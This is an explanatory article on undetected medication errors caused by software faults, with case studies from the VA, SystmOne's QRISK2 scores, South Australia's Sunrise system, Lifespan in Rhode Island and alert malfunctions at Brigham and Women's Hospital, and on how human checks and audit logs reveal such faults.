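# Undetected large-scale medication errors caused by AI, software or hardware failure, and how human oversight detects them

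## How does software take part in giving medicines?

A medication error is a preventable mistake in prescribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a medicine, whether or not it causes harm. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses have always made these errors, mostly one at a time. They misplace a decimal point, misread a label or give a dose twice. In many countries, prescriptions now pass through software at nearly every stage, which prevents many of these errors. But a single fault in a drug table, dose rule, infusion pump or AI model can repeat the same error for every patient who meets a certain condition, across a hospital or a whole country, before anyone notices.

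*Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization, gives the best current estimate of how many patients medicines harm preventably. It pooled 100 studies of 487,162 patients and found that about 1 in 20 suffered such harm. A quarter of that harm was severe or potentially life-threatening. The rate of preventable harm was 4% in high-income countries and 7% in the rest. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, so the estimate probably fits hospital patients better than the general public.

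An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from a medicine, whether or not an error caused it, so a bad reaction to a correctly chosen antibiotic counts as one. A patient who takes a double dose and is not harmed has had a medication error but no adverse drug event. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 1% for the share of medication errors that end in actual harm. The patients exposed to a software fault, those who received a wrong treatment because of it, and those whom the treatment harmed therefore need to be counted separately.

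### From order to bedside

A prescription goes through five steps: ordering, verification by a pharmacist, dispensing, administration and monitoring. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, an investigation by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), follows one prescription through these steps. It was for Felicity, a four-year-old with a complex heart condition. Doctors had found a blood clot in her leg, and her team agreed on dalteparin, an injected blood thinner, at 100 units per kilogram twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg, so the prescriber calculated a dose of 1,520 units by hand and rounded it to 1,500.

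**Ordering.** Clinicians order medicines through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's records, or through a prescribing system linked to it. Felicity's prescriber had to change the dose on the screen by hand but did not, so the order went through at 15,000 units, ten times the intended dose. Clinical decision support, software that turns patient data into alerts, scores or recommendations, can warn of such a dose, but Felicity's system did not detect it. HSIB found no standard for the safety functions a prescribing system needs when a hospital uses it for children. The human check is the prescriber rechecking the order, but HSIB cites a review in which only about half of doctors double-checked their calculations. The screen's layout can also affect what doctors order. In *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system*,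 pharmacists describe doctors who click whichever insulin comes first in the list.

**Verification.** A pharmacist reads the order on a screen and compares it with the patient's age, weight, test results and other medicines. This is the main human check on whether the prescription itself makes sense, and Felicity's order passed it. The check depends on staffing. HSIB found that at weekends some hospitals may have pharmacists only in the dispensary, away from the ward.

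**Dispensing.** In a large pharmacy, a robot may select, pack and label the medicine. On the ward, a computer-controlled cabinet may release it to a nurse. Staff scan barcodes, and a pharmacist or technician compares the product with the order. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Reducing Dispensing Errors for Patient Safety* (Ouda, Chaabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots reduce wrong-drug and wrong-dose errors and free pharmacists for clinical checks.

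**Administration.** A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software compares both with the order. For drugs given into a vein, a "smart" infusion pump controls the rate and stores dose limits. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* also describes calculators that help nurses adjust heparin or insulin infusions, and notes that barcodes on single doses reduce the need for manual double checks. Where a second nurse still checks, the two nurses may do so separately or together. Felicity received the tenfold dose five times over one weekend.

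**Monitoring.** Clinicians check for the medicine's effects with examinations, blood tests and scans, and the EHR can flag abnormal results. A later scan showed a new bleed in Felicity's brain.

HSIB distinguishes between checking that a syringe matches the prescription and verifying that the prescription is right for the child, which a nurse does by comparing it with an outside standard. Most of the equipment between the pharmacy and the bedside does only the first. A barcode scanner is very good at catching the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it cannot detect a mistake in the order itself. The weak point is therefore early in the process. Panagioti and colleagues found that 53% of preventable medication harm arose at ordering and prescribing, and another 36% at monitoring.

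### Rules, learned models and language models

Several kinds of software operate along this route, and they fail in different ways. One kind is the fixed rule, an instruction written by people, such as a maximum daily dose. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* gives the example of a child with a kidney disorder who needed potassium chloride. The prescribing system produced a high-severity alert because the order exceeded the standard daily maximum. The rule worked as written, but the specialist's dose was appropriate because the child was losing potassium in the urine. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, so a wrong threshold is applied to every patient the rule covers.

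A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Ouda and colleagues describe image-recognition models that identify tablets by their blister packs after training on large sets of photographs taken under standardised lighting. Because nobody wrote rules for what each pack looks like, an engineer can't trace a mistake to a faulty line of code and has to test the model on packs, including ones that differ from those in training.

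A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, generally combine speech recognition with an LLM. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found these errors, with 27 products in use and none regulated as a medical device. Although a scribe does not prescribe, a wrong drug name in its note becomes part of the record that the next prescriber consults. An LLM's wording can also vary from one run to the next, so several errors caused by one weakness may look unrelated.

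### What electronic prescribing improves

Electronic systems reduce medication errors. They make every order legible, offer ready-made doses and can warn of interactions before the prescriber signs. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) found a 15% lower risk of medication error across nine trials, after excluding three outliers. Most of the nine tested decision support. Tsang and colleagues reviewed 74 trials in primary care and found 46% higher odds of improvement on measures of medication safety, or 27% among only the trials at low risk of bias. Decision support worked better when clinicians also received regular feedback on their own prescribing.

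Before-and-after studies report larger benefits than randomised trials. *Effectiveness of enhanced computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support system* (Ong, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) found that, in children, the odds of an error were almost three times higher before the software was introduced than after. Such studies cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes the hospital made at the same time, so the randomised figures deserve more weight. Both kinds of study provide less evidence about harm than about errors. Colin and colleagues' estimate for adverse drug events is compatible with no effect, and Tsang and colleagues found 17% better odds from only 12 trials.

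Electronic prescribing also takes time to reduce errors. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35,260 orders at a children's hospital that introduced electronic prescribing ward by ward in random order. In the first 70 days, the overall error rate did not fall, and errors that could cause real harm rose by 62%. After a year, prescribing errors were 36% lower than with paper charts, but potentially harmful errors had only returned to roughly their original level.

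Software can also protect patients by checking more records than a team of pharmacists could reread by hand every week. In Salford, a dashboard called SMASH helps clinicians find hazardous prescriptions in general practice. NIHR PSRC: Greater Manchester's *Digital tools in GP practices can help reduce patient harm, study finds* (2026) reports a 40% fall in hazardous prescribing within a year, across 43 practices with more than 235,000 patients.

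All these results are averages, however. A 15% fall in errors overall is quite compatible with one drug being wrong every single time.

### Wrong actions and missing warnings

Software can contribute to a medication error by recommending or transmitting an incorrect dose, or by failing to show a warning that the patient's data should have triggered.

When software produces a wrong dose, people can see it. A dose of 15,000 units appeared on a screen and on a label, and anyone who knew the right range for a small child could have objected. If the software instead fails to show a warning, the screen looks the same as it does for a safe prescription, and only a clinician who already knows that a warning was due can notice that it is missing. The Pharmaceutical Journal cautions that users may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is safe. This is a form of automation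 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence instead of checking for oneself.

The absence of a warning is weak evidence that an order is safe, even when the software is working normally. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* examined 1,315 potentially harmful prescribing errors at a children's hospital and traced 428 of them, about a third, partly to the ordering system. The researchers tested each of these errors in the ordering system five years after its introduction and found that decision support was available to mitigate only 32.7% of them. Users of such a system routinely see dangerous orders go through without a warning, so a warning that has stopped working does not stand out. A fault that produces no warning and leaves the system looking normal to its users is a silent failure.

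### A thousand errors, or one error a thousand times

Suppose a hospital group processes a million orders, and clinicians make a slip in 0.1% of them. That gives about 1,000 different errors, such as a wrong dose or a wrong patient. Now suppose the clinicians make no slips, but the code mapping, the table that matches a drug code in one system to its code in another, has a fault. When doctors order the 0.5 mg tablet of warfarin, a blood thinner, the pharmacy system receives the code for the 5 mg tablet. If 0.1% of orders are for the 0.5 mg tablet, the fault also causes 1,000 errors, but they are identical. This is a systematic error, a mistake that is repeated in every case that meets some condition because the cases share one cause.

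Later checks affect these two sets of errors very differently. If each check catches half of the scattered slips that reach it, independently of the other checks, then one check leaves 500 errors, two leave 250 and three leave 125. If a single check misses a share *q* of errors, *n* independent checks miss *q* to the power *n*, which shrinks quickly as checks are added. This calculation does not apply to the mapping fault, because the later checks all rely on the same wrong entry.

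| Check | What it compares | Result for the warfarin fault |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit rule | 5 mg with the maximum dose | No alert, since 5 mg is an ordinary daily dose |
| Pharmacist's verification | The order on screen with the patient's data | Passes, unless the pharmacist looks up the earlier dose |
| Dispensing robot | The 5 mg code with the pack's barcode | Match |
| Nurse's scan | The tablet's barcode with the order | Match |
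| Second nurse | The tablet with the same order | Match |
| Patient | The tablet with the one taken at home | Possible mismatch in size or colour |
| Blood test | Clotting with the target range | Likely mismatch within days |

A third nurse or a second scanner would only add another match to the table. Most real situations lie between the two extremes. If a share *c* of errors is in data that every check relies on, the share that gets through is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ, which never falls below *c* however many checks a hospital adds. To lower *c*, the hospital needs a check that uses other information, such as the patient's memory, a fresh weighing, a phone call to the prescriber or a blood test.

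Two people can check a medicine separately and still rely on the same information, which is easy to overlook. HSIB distinguishes independent double-checking, where two nurses check without sharing what they found, from primed double-checking, where one suggests to the other what the answer should be. Checking independently protects against suggestion, but it doesn't help detect a wrong prescription if both nurses are comparing the syringe with that prescription.

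The example also overestimates how reliable people are. On paper charts, Westbrook and colleagues found 14.5 clinical prescribing errors per 100 orders, most of them minor, and the records held evidence that staff had detected only 9% of the errors. A year after the electronic system was introduced, that share was 17%. At the paper-chart rate, a million orders would contain about 145,000 ordinary errors, and the example's 1,000 identical errors would make up less than 1% of the total.

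Even the blood test, the strongest check in the table, tests only one patient at a time. A doctor who sees that a patient's blood is clotting too slowly will lower the dose, and may attribute the result to diet or another medicine. Several hundred doctors could correct the doses of a thousand patients this way without any doctor having a reason to suspect the table.

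## Which software faults have reached thousands of patients unnoticed?

The warfarin example was invented, but a similar fault corrupted drug data at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for more than two years. Other faults distorted heart-risk scores in British general practice, added digits to doses in South Australia and cut letters off prescriptions in Rhode Island. All four arose in conventional software, not in a machine-learning model or a physical device. The organisations involved worked out, at least roughly, what had gone wrong in the software, but they learned much less about what had happened to the patients.

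### Wrong drug identifiers at the VA

The VA is replacing its old record system, VistA, with one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched first, on 24 October 2020, and four more sites followed between March and June 2022. Another 166 medical centres stayed on VistA. Veterans can use any VA hospital, so the two systems had to share lists of medicines and allergies.

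They did this through a common database, the Health Data Repository. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, traced the route in VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024):

1. A doctor at a new-system site prescribes a medicine. The new system sends the prescription to the repository with the medicine's VA identifier, a number that belongs to that medicine alone.
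2. The patient later visits an old-system site, where another doctor orders a second medicine.
3. The old system fetches the identifiers of the patient's existing medicines from the repository. It compares the new order with them and warns of interactions, duplicates and allergies.

The fault was in the first step and involved prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When the pharmacy processed a prescription together with at least one other, an error in Oracle Health's message coding could attach the same identifier to different medicines. Patients still received the right medicines, and the new system still listed them correctly. Only the copy in the repository was wrong, but the old system's safety checks used that copy.

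Suppose a veteran takes warfarin and a stomach medicine, and both reach the repository under the stomach medicine's number. A doctor at a site that uses the old system then orders an antibiotic that is dangerous with warfarin. The software checks the antibiotic against the stomach medicine instead of the warfarin and shows no warning. A wrong number can also produce a false warning about a medicine the patient doesn't take.

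A false warning of this kind exposed the fault after it had gone unnoticed for 29 months. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an old-system site prescribed a medicine for a patient who had earlier received care at a new-system site, and an interaction warning appeared. Staff saw that the two medicines do not interact. Later that day, the VA's pharmacy data specialists and the staff who run the repository found the duplicated identifiers, and by evening the site had reported the fault and its cause to national leaders.

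Oracle Health had tested the connection, following a plan from the VA office in charge of the project. The testers checked that data travelled from the new system to the repository, but not that the data were still accurate when a doctor at an old-system site used them, so a message with a valid number for the wrong medicine could pass. To find the fault, a test would have needed a made-up patient with two mail-order prescriptions processed together, a new order at an old-system site that should trigger a warning, and someone checking whether the warning appeared.

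Oracle Health patched the coding on 7 April 2023, a week after the discovery. The patch corrected only new prescriptions, so the wrong identifiers already in the repository stayed there. The VA asked Oracle Health to resend the correct data but later withdrew the request. VA prescriptions last at most a year, so the VA's pharmacy council accepted that the remaining wrong entries would expire by 7 April 2024.

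In the meantime, the VA asked clinicians at old-system sites to check for drug interactions by hand whenever a patient had been treated at a new-system site. One VA leader said veterans commonly take 10 to 20 medicines or more. A full check of ten medicines covers 45 pairs, although a doctor adding one medicine needs to compare it only with the existing ten. VA leaders had no process for confirming that frontline staff had received the instructions or carried out the checks.

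VA OIG gives three patient counts, which are easy to confuse:

- **About 250,000 patients were at risk.** While tracing the identifier fault, the VA discovered others that sent missing, duplicate or incorrect medicine and allergy data to the repository. It could not tell whose data these had affected, so it counted everyone with a prescription (190,000) or a recorded allergy (126,000) at a new-system site. About 68,000 people were in both groups.
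- **About 120,000 patients had wrong data** because of the identifier fault.
- **About 67,000 of those 120,000** had also received care and prescriptions at old-system sites, where the software could have run a safety check on the wrong data.

The figure of 67,000 is the best measure of how many patients were exposed to the identifier fault, but it doesn't measure how many were treated wrongly. Many of them would have received a second medicine that was safe with everything else they took. Nobody has published how many should have triggered a warning but didn't, or how many were harmed.

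One patient's case shows how serious the wider data faults could be. MDedge's *Could EHR Pharmacy Errors Put Veterans at Risk?* describes a patient with adrenal insufficiency, who took prednisone to replace a hormone essential for life that the body was making too little of. On admission to a residential programme at a site using the old system, the patient did not receive the drug. Five days later the patient began behaving unusually and realised that more prednisone was needed, but a nurse said there was none on the medication list. The patient eventually found the active order on a personal phone and went to an emergency department.

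### Heart-risk scores in SystmOne

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British GPs use it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Doctors and academics derived the formula from GP and socio-economic data, so it has something in common with a learned model. The formula was sound, but the data that reached it inside SystmOne, a record system from the company TPP, was faulty.

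Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the QRISK2 tool before TPP built it into SystmOne. TPP also said there were errors in the mapping between QRISK2's coding scheme, Read 2, and SystmOne's, CTV3. If the mapping failed to match a patient's diagnosis to the right code, the formula would treat the patient as not having the disease and produce too low a score, while a harmless entry matched to a risk factor would make the score too high.

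The errors occurred when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for high-risk patients. Geddes's letter to practices for NHS England, *In full*, explains that a GP who cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details got an unaffected score. The GP entered the patient's age, blood pressure and medical history directly, so the software had no codes to translate. The online version of QRISK2 was accurate for the same reason.

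Any practice could therefore have found the fault by scoring a few patients twice, once with the data filled in automatically and once with it typed in by hand. But automatic filling exists to save GPs from typing, and nothing about the scores looked odd. Tests after the discovery suggested that the original and recalculated scores differed by a fairly small amount on average, and a score of 9% looks as believable as one of 11%.

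Those two scores can lead to opposite treatment decisions, though. Since 2014, England's guidelines had recommended offering statins when the ten-year risk exceeded 10% and lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. Before then the threshold was 20%. A patient whose true risk was 11% but whose score was 9% might never have heard about statins and might have had a preventable heart attack. With the numbers reversed, a patient could have taken a daily tablet for years for less benefit than the guidelines required. Some patients with mildly raised blood pressure could also have missed treatment for it, because their eligibility depended on a risk above 20%.

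TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and they may have affected scores as far back as 2009. Geddes's letter does not explain how the company noticed them. GPs stopped using the built-in calculator while TPP and public bodies investigated. On 9 June, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency confirmed that the problem was fixed (MHRA, 2016). It called the overall risk to patients low.

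TPP estimated that the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. NHS England also expected an average practice to review up to around 100 patients. The figure is best read as the number of records to check, since TPP expected that GPs could deal with most cases without seeing the patient. They would need to see again only a "handful" whom the error had moved across a treatment threshold. If each practice had even one such patient, the total would be 2,600.

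### An extra digit in South Australia

On 5 May 2021, staff at several South Australian hospitals received an urgent memo about Sunrise, the electronic record system they used to order medicines. Sunrise was sometimes repeating the last digit of a dose, so that 10 mg became 100 mg. In HR Career's *Software blamed for big doses*, Chris McGowan, head of the state health department, SA Health, gives the example of 17 mg becoming 177 mg.

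Repeating the last digit *d* of a whole-number dose *D* gives 10*D* + *d*, which is always 10 to 11 times the intended dose. An error of that size is often obvious. McGowan relied on this when he told reporters that he would be very surprised if the fault had gone unnoticed for long (InDaily, *SA Health still looking for answers over prescription dosage computer glitch*, 2021). He assumed that trained staff would react quickly to 177 mg on a prescription.

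That is plausible for most medicines, but some have a wide range of normal doses. Doctors prescribe prednisolone, a steroid, at 5 mg to 60 mg a day, so a 5 mg dose that became 55 mg could look deliberate. An intermittent fault is also harder to recognise than a constant one, because a doctor who re-enters the dose and sees the right number may assume they mistyped it the first time.

The cause seems to have been outside Sunrise, the prescribing software. SA Health's engineers reproduced the fault and suspected RemoteApp, a Microsoft feature through which staff opened Sunrise. Allscripts, which makes Sunrise, said its product was not directly responsible, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Australian hospitals investigate Microsoft software glitch that duplicates medication doses in EHR*. McDonald (2021), in *Microsoft RemoteApp pinged for causing dosage duplication error in SA EMR*,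 reported that RemoteApp had a known fault that repeated keystrokes. If RemoteApp was the cause, testing Sunrise alone would not have revealed the fault.

SA Health added an alert to the ordering screen and had doctors, nurses and pharmacists do extra reviews of prescriptions. It did not know how long the fault had lasted or how many wrong doses patients had received. When a member of the state's upper house asked how many patients the fault had affected, the health minister replied, "I haven't been given advice on that" (Parliament of South Australia, *Sunrise Electronic Medical Record*, 2021). HR Career's report that some patients had received more than ten times the necessary dose therefore went beyond what SA Health had established. The fault may have affected thousands of patients or only a few.

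A later fault in Sunrise, which did not involve medicines, lasted much longer. From November 2023 to June 2024, the software overwrote due dates that clinicians had updated after a scan, replacing them with dates calculated from the last menstrual period. A due date that is a week out looks normal, so the error was hard to notice. InDaily's *Glitch causes SA baby due date errors* (2024) reports that it affected more than 1,700 women. About 1,600 of them had given birth by the time SA Health announced the fault.

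### Two missing letters in Rhode Island

Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, introduced Siemens software to help doctors reconcile the medicines patients took before admission with those they should take afterwards. The blog post *Lifespan (Rhode Island)* (2011) reproduces Felice Freyer's Providence Journal report on a fault in the software. Doctors chose the right medicines, and the list looked right on the screen, but when the software printed it for a patient going home, it cut off a two-letter abbreviation after some drug names. Those letters indicated that a tablet should be slow-release or have a coating to protect the stomach.

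The printed prescription was therefore for a real medicine in the wrong form. Patients usually take slow-release tablets once a day and ordinary ones several times a day. Rhode Island's health director, Michael Fine, warned that in patients with angina or high blood pressure, the medicine could wear off during the day and leave them at risk of a heart attack or stroke. Lifespan's chief quality officer, Mary Reich Cooper, called the risk of harm very small.

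HealthExec's *Software glitch causes prescription error across R.I* reports that the software fault began in July 2010 at one hospital and as late as February 2011 at others. Lifespan discovered it on 25 October 2011 and fixed it within days. By then, around 2,000 patients had gone home with incorrect prescriptions.

Lifespan phoned these patients and found that most of those it reached already had the right medicine, because someone at the hospital, a pharmacist or an outside doctor had spotted the mistake. Yet the fault continued for 9 to 15 months, probably because each person who spotted a mistake, like the doctors in the warfarin example, was correcting one patient's treatment and had little reason to suspect the software.

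### How people discovered the faults

| | VA | QRISK2 in SystmOne | Sunrise | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Message coding attached wrong drug identifiers | Code mapping gave a risk formula wrong data | Repeated keystroke added a digit to doses | Printing cut off a two-letter abbreviation |
| **Duration** | October 2020 to April 2023; some data wrong for up to a year longer | 2009 to 2016 | Unknown; memo sent in May 2021 | 9 to 15 months, ending in October 2011 |
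| **Patients exposed** | About 120,000 with wrong identifiers, 67,000 of them also treated at old-system sites; about 250,000 at risk from all the data faults | 260,000 to 270,000, by TPP's estimate | Unknown | About 2,000 |
| **Who found it** | Staff at an old-system site, through a false warning | TPP | Not made public | Lifespan, after other people had corrected many of the prescriptions |
| **Known harm** | One documented emergency linked to the wider data faults; no overall count | No count; regulator judged the risk low | None known in May 2021 | None, according to Lifespan |
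| **Look-back review** | No overall strategy by December 2023; OIG closed its recommendation in May 2025 | GPs worked from lists of recalculated scores | Promised; no published result known | Phone calls to patients |
| **Patients told** | Not by late 2023; OIG closed its recommendation in November 2024 | NHS England asked GPs to tell those with a significantly wrong score | No known notification | Yes, starting within about a week |

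The two longest-lasting faults, at the VA and in SystmOne, left out warnings and produced believable numbers. Anyone who knew which form of the drug the patient needed could see the Lifespan error, and many people did, but it took a long time to recognise that the mistakes had a common cause. Telling hospital staff to be more vigilant would help with errors like Lifespan's, at least for individual patients, but it would have done little about a low risk score that looked normal.

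Luck also helped the VA find its fault, because a wrong identifier happened to produce a false warning and staff questioned it. Clinicians dismiss many warnings and could easily have dismissed this one. If the wrong identifiers had only suppressed warnings, the VA might not have found the fault in 2023.

There is no evidence that a regulator or a routine audit discovered the fault in any of the four cases. However, four cases are too few to show how such faults are usually discovered, and they are not a random sample. The table includes only faults that someone found and made public, so it omits those that stay hidden or that a hospital fixes without an announcement. The real average duration could be longer or shorter than these cases suggest.

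### Why "no harm found" may mean that nobody could look

After a fault of this kind, a hospital can search past records to find out which patients the fault affected and whether it harmed them. This is called a look-back review. The reviewers need a list of exposed patients, a record of what the software did for each one, and a way to distinguish the fault's effects from other causes.

In a smaller incident at the VA's Columbus site, nurses used a button labelled "complete" to show that they had finished reviewing a patient's medicines. The button made the medicine order inactive, and the software did not notify the doctor. By January 2023, nurses had unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients. The site's chief of staff could start a retrospective review because every cancellation had left an entry in the record.

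A warning that never appeared leaves no such entry. The VA could still have reconstructed many of the missing warnings, because the new system held the correct medicine lists. It could have rerun the old system's safety checks for the 67,000 patients with the right identifiers to find the orders that should have triggered a warning. Clinicians could then have checked those patients' notes for bleeding, allergic reactions and other harm. As of December 2023, a VA leader knew of no comprehensive strategy for reviewing patients' past care.

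VA OIG recommended such a strategy. Its list of recommendations records this one as closed and implemented on 19 May 2025, more than two years after the discovery, but doesn't include the number of patients harmed. The closure means that the inspector general accepted the VA's action, but it doesn't establish that the VA found no harm.

With SystmOne, GPs could not tell from the records alone whether a patient's original statin prescription had been a mistake. The new scores used each patient's latest data, so a change could reflect ageing or a new illness as well as the corrected mapping. Statins had also lowered the cholesterol, and therefore the scores, of patients already taking them. NHS England advised GPs to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be. They could stay on the statin or try stopping it, with a new risk score every year if they stopped.

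Missed statins are even harder to investigate, because the harm would be a slightly higher rate of heart attacks and strokes, which are already common. Suppose the fault kept one patient in each of the 2,600 practices off a statin, each had a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and the drug would have cut that risk by a quarter. About 312 of them would have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 234 if they had taken the drug. The fault would have caused 78 of these events, but a doctor reading all 312 patients' notes could not tell which. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the difference, and real groups would be less closely matched than in this example.

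The South Australian minister's statement that he knew of no adverse outcomes is almost no evidence either way, because he made it the day after the memo went out, when SA Health still had no count of the patients who had received a wrong dose. Lifespan's finding in Rhode Island is stronger because staff spoke to most of the patients. But patients reached by phone in November could easily have left out a dizzy spell or hospital visit from March that they had never connected with a tablet, and some patients had not called back.

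Even harm that staff record can be disputed. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* (Donovan Smith and Butler) reports that VA safety staff had logged 4,601 cases of harm in which the new record system as a whole played a role, ten of them classed as catastrophic. A VA spokesman replied that more than 99% had caused no actual harm and that staff had been told to flag every potential problem. The cases include delays, lost appointments and many other problems, so the total cannot be used to estimate harm from the wrong identifiers.

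### Telling patients

Lifespan began contacting patients within about a week of finding its fault and had reached more than 90% of them by 2 November. It offered to pay for a doctor's visit to go over their medicines. NHS England gave GPs template letters and arranged for a national body to trace patients who had moved to a practice with different software. It asked GPs to inform everyone with a clinically significant wrong score, but allowed them to tell lower-priority patients when they next came in.

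The VA was much slower. In the summer of 2023, a review team drafted a letter that mentioned "some issues" with how the record systems communicated and asked patients to bring their medicines to appointments in the original containers, but did not explain the risk of harm. The team called the letter a general safety communication and expressly said it was not a disclosure, which is the VA's formal process for telling many patients that a problem in its systems may have affected them. One VA leader told inspectors that not calling it a disclosure would let the department send fewer letters and avoid notifying Congress and the media.

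The plan went to local leaders in August, still marked as a draft, with no date and nobody assigned to send the letters. In October, a leader at the Columbus site said staff had taken no action because they didn't know whether the plan was final. VA OIG found that the lack of disclosure was inconsistent with the department's policy. It closed its recommendation on notifying patients on 7 November 2024, 19 months after the discovery.

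Such letters call for caution because most of the 250,000 people had probably suffered no harm, and a frightening letter can lead someone to stop a medicine they need. In the QRISK2 case, the MHRA addressed that danger by telling patients to continue their prescribed medication. A letter can include this advice along with an explanation of the risk.

Telling patients about a fault is a safety measure as well as a courtesy, because they have information that does not come from the faulty database. The patient without prednisone knew that a medicine was missing and found the proof on a phone. Donovan Smith and Butler describe another patient in Columbus whose morphine prescription showed double the dose the doctor had entered. The patient caught the error because the pills were a different colour. A veteran who knows that a hospital on the old system may have the wrong medication list has a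 reason to read out the correct one.

### The VA since 2024, and AI models

All nine recommendations from VA OIG's 2024 report were closed by 26 August 2025, including one on correcting the inaccurate data in the repository. The inspector general still considered the wider project a major concern in January 2026, as the VA prepared to install the system at 13 more sites that year (Nextgov, *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge*, 2026). *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reported in November that the association wanted independent patient safety reviews before any further installations. The VA expects to finish in 2031 at the earliest, and until then patients' data will have to pass correctly between the two systems.

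The new system had another medication-related fault in 2025. On 5 September, the VA told doctors and pharmacists to stop using a tool that verifies doses, because they could not tell which of its content was correct. Donovan Smith and Butler found that someone had first reported the problem eight weeks earlier. The VA's spokesman said neither this nor the other incidents the reporters raised had affected patient care.

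It is hard to tell whether a learned model has already caused errors on a similar scale, partly because some health services are not set up to notice them. According to FedScoop, the VA's inspector general found that the department had given clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper safeguards and had limited ability to monitor errors. FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the tools' risks.

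## Why do safety alerts fail silently, and can logs reveal it?

The VA discovered its wrong drug identifiers because one of them produced a false warning. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a reminder about a heart medicine stopped appearing for new patients, and no one noticed for more than three years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this fault and three others at the hospital in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. They found only two earlier reports of similar faults, both more than 20 years old. Later studies of the subject build on theirs.

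### The missing thyroid reminder

Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms but often affects the thyroid gland, so the Brigham wanted every patient on it to have a thyroid blood test once a year. A fixed rule in its outpatient record system suggested the test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid test from the past year. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating this reminder and opened the records of several test patients who met both conditions, but the reminder did not appear.

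The fault began in November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule, which still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their doctors continued to see the reminder. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no observable effect for the first twelve months. After that, the reminders dwindled as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and were replaced by patients with the new one.

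Staff corrected the rule the day after the demonstration. To estimate how many reminders were missing, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and for quieter weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the faulty period, but the software showed only 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient could trigger the reminder many times. The study doesn't report how many patients went without a thyroid test, and some doctors will have ordered one without a reminder.

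### Too few alerts and too many

The team then plotted how often each of the system's 201 active alerts appeared on a screen each day. One graph immediately looked wrong because a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the same reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. Neither condition specified which answers to accept, so the software treated both as false for every child. Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 reminders failed to appear over 850 days. Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule by hand, but that log had no entry for this one since 2006. A little-known automatic log did show edits, but a bug had scrambled their order and dates, so the team restored old backup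 tapes and compared the rule before and after the change. They never learned why someone had edited it.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system fired 1.24 million alerts in a period when the researchers would have expected about 381,000. It recommended a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. The last fault began when a server restarted and its drug classification service stopped classifying aspirin or any other medicine as an antiplatelet. Doctors saw reminders to prescribe aspirin to heart patients who already took it, and about 70,000 unnecessary reminders appeared in 19 days.

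Users complained about both of these faults almost at once. Staff fixed the upgrade within days but took weeks to trace the aspirin fault to its source. The two faults that removed reminders left nothing on the screen for users to complain about, and one lasted more than two years and the other more than three.

The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 (93%) had seen at least one such malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from user reports, but only six had found any by reviewing data on how their alerts performed. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and those who had seen a malfunction may have been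 more likely to reply, so 93% is not a reliable estimate for hospitals in general. The survey is still good evidence that the Brigham was not unusual.

### How rules break

In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues published a larger collection, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, which sorts 68 cases from 14 American healthcare organisations by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
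| Staff built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | An analyst types 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins omits the low-molecular-weight ones |
| A new code or term appeared | 10 | A new brand of a drug is missing from the rule's list |
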